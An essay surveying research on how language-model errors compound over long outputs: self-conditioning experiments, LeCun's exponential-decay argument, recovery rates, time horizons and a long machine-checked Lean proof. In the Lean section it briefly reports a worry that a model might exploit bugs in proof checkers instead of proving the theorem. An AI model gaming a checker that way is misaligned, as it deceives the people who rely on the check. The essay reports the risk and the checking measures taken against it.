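Adding mistakes to the training data doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model to correct itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognize and correct them. The training did not significantly improve performance even on simple tasks, and models that caught their own errors often repeated them. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to differences between the artificial errors and the models' own. That mismatch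 may help explain why reinforcement learning, where a model practices on its own output, has worked better.

### Writing like an expert

The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* suggests that post-training can make models rely more heavily on their own guesses. Its example is a text in which a Princeton physics professor names the leading simulation method in an obscure field. A reader with no knowledge of the field can still infer that the method probably is the leading one, and that the professor won't retract the claim two paragraphs later. Instruction tuning trains a model to write like an ideal expert on every topic. According to the post, the model then treats claims it has made up as if an expert had written them.

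In the composer example, the token "1872" should raise the probability of H2 from 0.40 to 0.50 if its writer is right 60% of the time, and to 0.985 if the writer is right 99% of the time. So a model that has learned to treat the text as expert writing will update much further on the same random draw.

The post also explains why this is hard to train away. An annotator who knows the truth can write a good example answer, but writing a good "I don't know" also requires knowing what the model doesn't know.

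One commenter asked whether models rarely correct themselves simply because they are trained to produce good writing, which rarely contains corrections. Either explanation would account for few retractions, and the post has no measurements that could distinguish between them. One test would be whether the same guess shifts later probabilities further in a post-trained model than in its base model. Another commenter pointed to a published example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began a statement, wrote that it had not yet worked out the fact it needed, and went back to derive it. This fits the idea that training on results, rather than on polished text, weakens the effect.

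### Snowballing

Researchers noticed the effect in factual answers before they had much data on its cause. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues described hallucination snowballing, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with further false claims. When they asked the model about those claims separately, it often rejected them. The later errors therefore seemed to result from the first answer rather than from a lack of knowledge.

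Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation on obscure questions. They collected 111 answers from three post-trained models, each answer containing a wrong fact that led to further claims. They then replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced it by about as much. When they asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of 111 cases.

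So on these questions, the first error did not hide knowledge that the models would otherwise have used. It is less clear why any replacement helped. The original fact may have supported a chain of false details that the new one didn't. However, the researchers had picked answers in which further claims followed the error, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors anyway. Keeping the original error and randomly resampling the text after it would show how much of the fall in errors came from this selection.

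Missing knowledge doesn't explain every first error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the post-trained versions' wrong answers, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to an answer. This share rose with model size. For such questions, resampling from the start has a good chance of producing the right answer, but resampling only the text after the wrong token does not.

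In Chakrabarti's data, a claim was also more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size, from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model did better in both situations, which seems to contradict Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable, but its error rate rose more after an unsupported claim. Some of that rise may come from hard topics, where errors would cluster even if none caused another. Chakrabarti tried to limit this by using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but a single answer can still have easy and hard parts.

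### A running sum with errors in its history

The clearest evidence that a model's earlier errors cause later ones comes from a task that needs no outside knowledge. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

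A turn counted as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If a model wrongly wrote 58 after "coach" and then correctly added 10 to get 68, the second turn counted as correct.

All but the smallest of the tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. (The next section covers how such success rates depend on length.) Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, so the errors came from combining these steps while keeping track of the total.

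Longer input alone could explain the decline. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share of wrong totals in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history had the same length and format whatever its error rate, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had an effect. The drop was smaller for larger models, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But as the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, which helps them learn from worked examples but may also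 lead them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

A calculation shows why a good predictor of text might do this. Suppose 95% of the bookkeepers in the training text make an error in 1% of entries, and the other 5% make one in 30%. Before seeing any entries, the predictor should put the chance of an error at 2.5%. After one error, the chance that the bookkeeper is a careless one rises from 5% to 61%, and the chance of an error in the next entry rises to 19%. This is a good way to predict an unknown bookkeeper's entries, but a model that does the bookkeeping this way becomes more likely to make errors after its first one. Douglas and colleagues point out more generally that a predictive model can use its own actions as evidence of what kind of agent is acting.

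Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by searching annotated agent failures on three benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimated that this described about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment because nobody changed the agents' histories to test the effect. An agent may also repeat a bad search because it can't come up with a better one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks.

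### Why thinking models were unaffected

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each reply. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models away from continuing the preceding text and toward completing the task. Alternatively, the models may have started fresh on each turn, because the program removes their reasoning from earlier turns. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

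Written reasoning alone doesn't seem to stop earlier errors from lowering a model's accuracy. When the researchers asked Gemma3 models to reason step by step and gave them artificial histories containing such reasoning, errors in the history still made them less accurate. This result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the Gemma3 models differed from the Qwen3 models both in their training and in having the earlier reasoning in their input. Testing a thinking model with its earlier reasoning left in the history would help separate the two explanations.

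Removing old turns from the input also helped. The fewer recent turns the researchers kept, the longer Gemma3 12B continued without errors. This works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last one and the new number. But an agent might retry a plan it had rejected if the turns explaining why were removed. A shorter history also reduces the effect of length, so this test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

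Asking models to check themselves was less successful. The researchers told them to verify the previous total in each turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks used up their context window and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and often made mistakes in the checks.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that thinking doesn't protect a model from every kind of earlier error. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems, either alone or together with one or two failed attempts, and told the models to check each attempt before writing a new solution. The failed attempts came from three strong open-weight models, so they were often not the tested model's own. On selected problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single failed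 attempt had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy with problem only | Accuracy with one failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and on some other sets of problems they lost almost none. For most models and tasks, accuracy fell even when the models were told that the attempt was wrong. To see what the models took from the failed attempts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The new solutions were more similar in structure to the failed attempts than solutions written without seeing them, so the models were reusing parts of the reasoning, not just the final answer.

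These results are consistent with those of Sinha and colleagues. A thinking model can work out the running sum by going back to the words and numbers, without using its earlier totals. In the competition problems, it had to read the failed attempt closely to check it. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be enough protection, since the reasoning models in the second study were still affected. I think this makes it more likely that the thinking models did well on the running sum because they didn't use their earlier answers.

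A model's reliability on a problem may not protect it much from errors in earlier turns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each problem over 50 attempts, with and without errors in earlier turns. For Gemma2 9B, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. After ten, the model was no more likely to solve the problems it usually solved without the errors than to solve the others. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of problems, the correlation was still 0.73 after two wrong answers.

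### Which part of a long task fails

A model can start making mistakes late in a task without getting worse at every part of it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, process a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval scored each of these abilities separately.

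The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and errors in the codes and sums did not clearly rise. But the rate of first errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Some of these later errors involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and in others the model reported a new code as a duplicate. The rate seemed to rise even when no earlier step contained an error of any kind, though this comparison includes very few errors. If that rise is real, self-conditioning can't be the whole cause of the decline.

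Serval then added 10 to the correct value of one of the model's own counters in its history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it in the steps that were checked. When each later message began with a reminder of the true value, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, typically after one step.

This failure differs from the one in the running sum, where the model correctly added 1 to the previous value, but that value was already wrong. Sinha and colleagues' scoring would count those steps as correct. A task can therefore fail because of an earlier error, even if the model makes no new ones.

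A single reminder did not reliably correct the counter. In another test, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the counter go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct value each time, the counter never went wrong, while neutral text of the same length didn't help. When the reminder came only once, after the first error, 5 of 15 runs never recovered, and another 4 recovered for at least five steps but later went wrong again. The experimenter supplied the reminders, so an agent in use would need its own trustworthy record, such as a counter kept by an ordinary program. The results also cover only one small model and a very simple counter.

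### When earlier output helps

A model's own output can also help it, especially as a record of calculations. When Sinha and colleagues gave models several words in a single turn and required an immediate total, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not handle more than six words. Working step by step helped considerably, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100 numbers. A partial total such as 57 adds no new information about the dictionary, but it saves the network from recalculating the sum for every later token.

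*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) suggests that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, which makes the model's early output less certain and more biased. On this account, the input becomes more familiar as the model's own text accumulates, and the model can plan further ahead.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each wrote sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers tried to predict each guess from the model's internal vectors eight tokens earlier. The predictions were fairly poor early in a sequence, but later they explained nearly 80% of the variation between sequences for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. The researchers interpret this as stronger planning, but the models used greedy decoding, which can make a model repeat itself, and repetition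 is also easy to predict. The experiment doesn't show whether the later guesses were better.

In a second experiment, the researchers could compare the models' output with a correct answer. They showed the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had them continue the list with 64 more. They then started again with only each model's own numbers as the examples. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real numbers and 9.4 after its own. When the true average was 50, the figures were 43.7 and 49.2.

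The benefit was inconsistent. Across both models and seven averages, the first number was significantly off in 10 of 14 cases after the real examples and in 6 of 14 after the model's own. But for Llama, its own examples made the first number less accurate when the true average was 30 or −30, and for Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of examples was never statistically significant. The model also generated its list from the original 64 numbers, so the list couldn't add any information about the average, though it may have put the existing information into a form that the network could use more easily.

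## Do errors accumulate with length?

A model whose mistakes lead to further mistakes might seem bound to fail at any long enough task. In March 2023, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the simpler argument that even a small, steady error rate ruins long outputs. One of his slides called models that write one token at a time "doomed".

Let $e$ be the per-step error rate, the chance that one step of an output introduces an error. The chance that all $n$ steps are right is then

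$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an output of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being free of errors. At 1,000 steps, the chance is 0.004%.

### One formula, two conclusions

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes the decay by its half-life, the length at which the chance of a faultless output falls to 50%. For small error rates it is

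$$n_{1/2} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{e}$$

which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%.

Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra to argue for optimism. If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 1-e$, the longest task it can complete with a success rate of $s$ has about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. They call this the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
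|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Each doubling of the horizon also requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. For the 50% horizon to grow from one step to two, four, eight and sixteen, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide fast growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

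Defenders of LeCun's argument say that halving the error rate is hard and only doubles the length of a reliable output. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about how far error rates can fall, which the formula doesn't determine.

### Why token probabilities don't give the error rate

One minus the probability of the sampled token is a poor estimate of $e$. If a story can begin with any of ten equally good words and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, the estimate is 0.9, even though none of those words would be an error. The estimate can also be too low, as when a model has a misconception and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, which makes the estimate 0.01.

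| Case | Probability of the sampled token | One minus that probability | Chance that the sampled token is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good openings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Confident misconception | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

A long text has a tiny sequence probability even when it is correct, because that probability is the chance of producing exactly those words, and the same content could be worded in many other ways. A low sequence probability therefore doesn't show that a long text is likely to be wrong.

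*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) avoids this problem by assuming that each prompt has only one right response. The error rate is then one minus the probability of the right token, given that all earlier tokens were right. If this rate is 1% for every token, a 200-token response has about an 87% chance of containing an error. But calculating the rate requires knowing the right response, and most requests have more than one.

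The 1% error rate in these examples is illustrative, and any such rate depends on what counts as a step. If an agent's messages are 500 tokens long and 1% of them introduce an error, the rate per token is only about 0.002%. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) cites work by Dziri and colleagues in which success fell with the number of operations that build on each other, not simply with the number of tokens.

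### Error rates that change along the way

Miranda names three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Independence matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$, given that every earlier step was right. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

whether or not the errors are independent. What matters is how $e_t$ changes in outputs that have been right so far.

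The error rate per step can fall as outputs get longer because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.1% per step on half of its tasks and 5% on the other half. The average is 2.55%. If every task had that rate, about 8% of 100-step outputs and almost no 1,000-step outputs would be free of errors. With the two separate rates, the shares are 46% and 18%. Most of the hard tasks go wrong early, so the outputs that are still correct after 100 steps come almost entirely from the easy half, where the error rate is 0.1%.

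The error rate can also rise, for example because the model handles long inputs less well. LeCun's formula then overestimates the share of error-free outputs. If the rate starts near 0.1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points with each step, 54% of outputs are still error-free after 100 steps and 11% after 200. At a constant 0.1%, the shares are 90% and 82%.

Self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors after its own errors, can't lower the chance of a faultless output, because it begins only after the first error. In the running-sum test, Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With no earlier mistakes, its chance of an error must therefore have averaged more than 4.5% per turn, even though it was nearly perfect on the first turn. Something other than its own errors must have made the later turns harder. Part of the reason may be that the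 total starts at zero, so the first turn requires no real addition.

Self-conditioning matters when an output can still succeed after an error, because it makes the model less likely to recover.

### Getting back on track

The assumption that errors are permanent has the largest effect. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that moves between two states, on track and off track. Let $e$ be the chance of leaving the track at each step and $r$ the chance of returning to it. If $x_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

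$$x_{t+1} = (1-e)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t)$$

In the long run the probability stops changing. Setting $x_{t+1} = x_t = x$ gives $ex = r(1-x)$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 20%, this is 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95. The full solution, starting on track, is

$$x_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

The last term shrinks quickly, so the probability is 0.96 after ten steps and stays close to 0.95 however long the output gets. With $r = 0$, the formula reduces to LeCun's $(1-e)^n$.

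A run of 1,000 steps therefore has a 95% chance of ending on track but only a 0.004% chance of containing no error. It will typically go off track nine or ten times, for about five steps each time. The 95% figure matters for a calculation, where only the final answer counts, while the 0.004% figure matters for a surgical robot, where any error along the way could cause harm.

The result depends heavily on the recovery rate. If self-conditioning cuts it from 20% to 0.1%, the long-run chance of being on track falls from 95% to 9%. In Serval's test with the altered counter, the model never corrected the wrong value unless a reminder supplied the true one, so the recovery rate without a reminder was apparently zero.

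Some errors can't be undone, like deleting the only copy of a customer's records. If one error in 100 is of this kind, the agent has roughly a 90% chance of avoiding them for 1,000 steps. The exponential decay returns, but with a half-life of about 7,000 steps instead of 69.

An outside checker can raise the recovery rate. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate per step, and a program checks each step and has the model redo any faulty one. Finishing 1,000 steps then takes about 1,010 attempts on average. If the program can check only the finished output and the model has to start over after each failure, it takes about 23,000 complete drafts on average, or 23 million steps. Checking each step makes the expected number of steps grow in proportion to the output's length instead of exponentially.

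The checker has to catch the errors the model actually makes. If the model gets about 1% of steps wrong and the checker misses 1% of those, the error rate falls to about 0.01% per step, and around 90% of 1,000-step outputs have no errors. A second copy of the same model could be a much worse checker, because it would probably share the model's misconceptions.

### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that LeCun's formula treats all tokens alike. They separate key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is about

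$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

It is a reasonable distinction, but concentrating the risk in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. For small error rates, the chance of a faultless output depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, $k e_{\text{key}} + (n-k) e_{\text{non}}$. Here are three ways to distribute the risk in a 1,000-token output:

| Distribution of risk | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
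|---|---|---|
| 1% at every token | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 11.1% at 90 key tokens, none elsewhere | 10 | 0.00002 |
| 1% at 90 key tokens, none elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.40 |

Moving all the risk to the key tokens leaves the expected number of errors at ten and slightly lowers the chance of making none. That chance is much higher in the last row because it has one expected error instead of ten.

Arbuzov and colleagues also propose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. A long argument may depend on a limited number of decisions, for example. This would slow the decay considerably. Suppose key tokens have a 2% error rate and the other tokens never go wrong:

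| Number of key tokens | Chance of no error in 100 tokens | Chance of no error in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 0.83 | 0.00000001 |
| Square root of the length | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Five more for each tenfold increase in length, from ten at 100 tokens | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Always ten | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The direct evidence in their paper fits the first row best. They cite a study by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the decay is still exponential, only slower. The other rows also require the error rate of ordinary tokens to fall towards zero. At a constant error rate of 0.01%, those tokens alone would reduce the chance of a faultless 10,000-token text to about 37%.

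Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on one set of tasks. They also argue that a uniform error rate can't explain the gains from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. I think it can. If each solution is right 37% of the time and the wrong ones scatter over many different answers, the most common answer will usually be right, even if LeCun's formula holds exactly for every solution.

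### Drifting away from human text

In online debates, one defender of LeCun's argument gave a version that starts from exposure bias and doesn't require counting errors. The defender argued that if a model's distribution differs at all from that of human text, its output should become less and less like anything in its training text.

Let $P$ be the distribution of human text and $Q$ the model's. A typical human text of $n$ tokens has a probability under $P$ of about $e^{-nH(P)}$, where $H$ is the entropy per token and $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. The corresponding figure for text from the model is about $e^{-n(H(Q)+D(Q\|P))}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence per token. The ratio between the two is $e^{-gn}$, with

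$$g = H(Q) + D(Q\|P) - H(P)$$

With $g$ = 0.01, a 1,000-token output from the model is about 22,000 times less probable than a typical human text of that length. The defender concluded that a model must work further outside what it learned as its output gets longer.

The argument holds only if $g$ is positive, but $g$ can be negative. Suppose that in human text a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while the model always writes "heads". Then $H(P)$ is 0.67, $H(Q)$ is 0 and $D(Q\|P)$ is 0.51, so $g$ is −0.16. A long list of heads is more probable under $P$ than a typical list of tosses, although the coin would almost never produce it. Post-training and low temperatures often make a model's output less varied in this way.

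Even where $g$ is positive, improbable text can still be correct. If an author writes "however" wherever most people write "but", the text also becomes exponentially less probable as it gets longer. Another participant in the debate replied that the aim is for each thought to follow sensibly from the last, not to reproduce a particular person's sequence of words.

Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, contains a more precise form of the worry. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace it to work by Kääriäinen in 2006 and by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose the program makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations the expert also met. In the worst case, it never finds its way back, and every later step is wrong too. An error at step $t$ then spoils $n-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

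$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \varepsilon\,(n-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, n(n+1)}{2}$$

The upper limit on the average number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 20 in a task of 200. The average can be much lower if the program can recover from errors. With a 20% chance of recovering at each step, it is only about 0.5 wrong steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one, so it grows in proportion to length.

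The usual remedy in imitation learning is to show the model how to continue after its own mistakes. LeCun's defenders doubted that this was practical for language, because people would have to write corrections for so many kinds of errors. Reinforcement learning avoids much of that work when a program can check the result, because the model makes its own mistakes and gets a reward only if it still reaches the right answer.

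One reply in the debate, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite from the writer Gwern, was that models revise their answers. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong result, then detect and correct the error, so the chance of a wrong final answer can rise and then fall. The defender accepted this as an answer to the claim that errors only ever accumulate, but held that drift was a separate problem, which revision didn't obviously solve. That seems logically right, but experiments are needed to show whether drift causes failures in practice. After some days of debate, the defender no longer felt sure that language models were doomed.

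### A step that training never taught

Both LeCun's formula and the replies to it assume that the model has learned to take each step fairly reliably. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe tasks where it hasn't, even though the tasks are easy and the training data contain no mistakes.

The example is a graph in which several paths of equal length lead outwards from a central point. The model is given a shuffled list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write down the path between them. A simple method is to begin at the goal and follow the connections back to the center.

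In training, though, the model predicts each point of the path with all the earlier points already in its input. From the second point after the center onwards, it can find each point by looking up the only outward connection from the previous one, without knowing the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's face. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the first point after the center still requires planning, and that single prediction gives the model too little guidance to discover the method.

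When such a model has to find a path itself, it can only guess the first point and then follow the chosen path perfectly to its end. With five paths, it would be right 20% of the time. The error rate is 80% at the first token and zero at all the others, so the success rate stays at 20% however long the path is. Over a path of 20 tokens, the average error rate is 4%, from which LeCun's formula would wrongly predict a success rate of 44% and a steady decline with length.

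Bachmann and Nagarajan found this failure in both a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network. They argue that checking and backtracking can't recover a plan the model never learned. A checker could still reject wrong paths until a guess succeeds, which takes five attempts on average. But if a task has ten such decisions in a row and the checker tests only the end result, success takes almost ten million attempts on average.

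Training the model to predict several future tokens at once, without showing it the earlier ones, solved the problem in some settings. So the failure comes from how the model was trained, not from writing one token at a time.

### Longer tasks in 2025 and 2026

Writing out reasoning made models more reliable in the running-sum test, whereas it should make them less reliable if every extra token added risk. DeepSeek-V3 could add six numbers in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, could add over 100. The test required 80% accuracy, so LeCun's formula gives an error rate per number of over 3% for DeepSeek-V3 and about 0.2% or less for DeepSeek-R1. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The implied error rate for GPT-5 is about 0.01% per number, after any corrections it made while reasoning.

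The best-known measurements on more realistic tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long a skilled person takes on each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR measured a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Without written reasoning, the same model probably has a horizon of only 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.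 That estimate comes from a different set of tasks, but the gap is so large that the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain all of it.

The exact horizons are uncertain. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The trend in horizons is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

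Longer horizons don't by themselves refute LeCun's formula, because a lower error rate would also produce them. If the risk of error is constant for each minute of human work, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes means an error rate of about 0.5% per minute, and a 40-hour horizon means about 0.03%. Miranda thinks AI companies have done roughly this, using more data, computing power and post-training to reduce the error rate until models could handle the lengths users need. On this view, the formula is right, but the limit on length that it seemed to imply keeps rising as the error rate falls.

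How success depends on length is a better test. With a constant risk per minute, the 80% horizon should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon, since $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$ is 0.32. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. So GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute would predict from its 50% horizon. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, because a model fails at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

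Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from constant risk in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, a system that completes half of the 30-minute tasks would complete about 95% of the 2-minute ones.

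Neither result is a clean test of the formula, because a minute of human work isn't a step of the model's output, and long tasks may differ from short ones in more than length. But the results make it hard to defend a single error rate for every minute of every task.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The longest faultless output so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

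If each of the 17 million lines had the same chance of containing a permanent error, a 50% chance of getting them all right would require an error rate of about one in 25 million. No one has measured a rate anywhere near that low for a language model writing unchecked text. Writing in Lean doesn't require such a low rate, because Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every proof, rejects a faulty step however plausible it looks, and the author can then replace that step without starting again.

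The checks on the finished proof were unusually thorough. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, as did independently written checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* why one checker isn't enough. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. The community used Breitner's own checker on this proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

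A proof checker also can't check whether the author has stated the intended theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore compared the statement Alpöge proved with the version in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already examined. Two independent tools confirmed that the two statements were the same.

The proof is a counterexample to the claim that a system built on token prediction can't produce a very long output that is entirely correct. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model makes mistakes, because the published files contain only the steps that were kept. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the length of the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said afterwards that most of the proof was probably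 unnecessary. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months, so he may have corrected some of the mistakes himself.

A checker doesn't prevent all wasted effort either. It can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that the lemma will help prove the theorem, so a model could write true statements forever without getting any closer to a proof.

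Models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest available, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

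These results fit the idea that reliable checking makes long outputs possible, but they aren't evidence that errors accumulate, because scoring an argument is a short task and a model that lacks judgment can do it badly from the first step. In the online debate, LeCun's defender predicted that models would have the most trouble in fields like science, where people publish polished papers and rarely show how they corrected their mistakes. Mathematics is such a field, yet models have made some of their greatest advances there. Having a checker seems to have mattered more than having many written corrections.

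### LeCun's position in 2026

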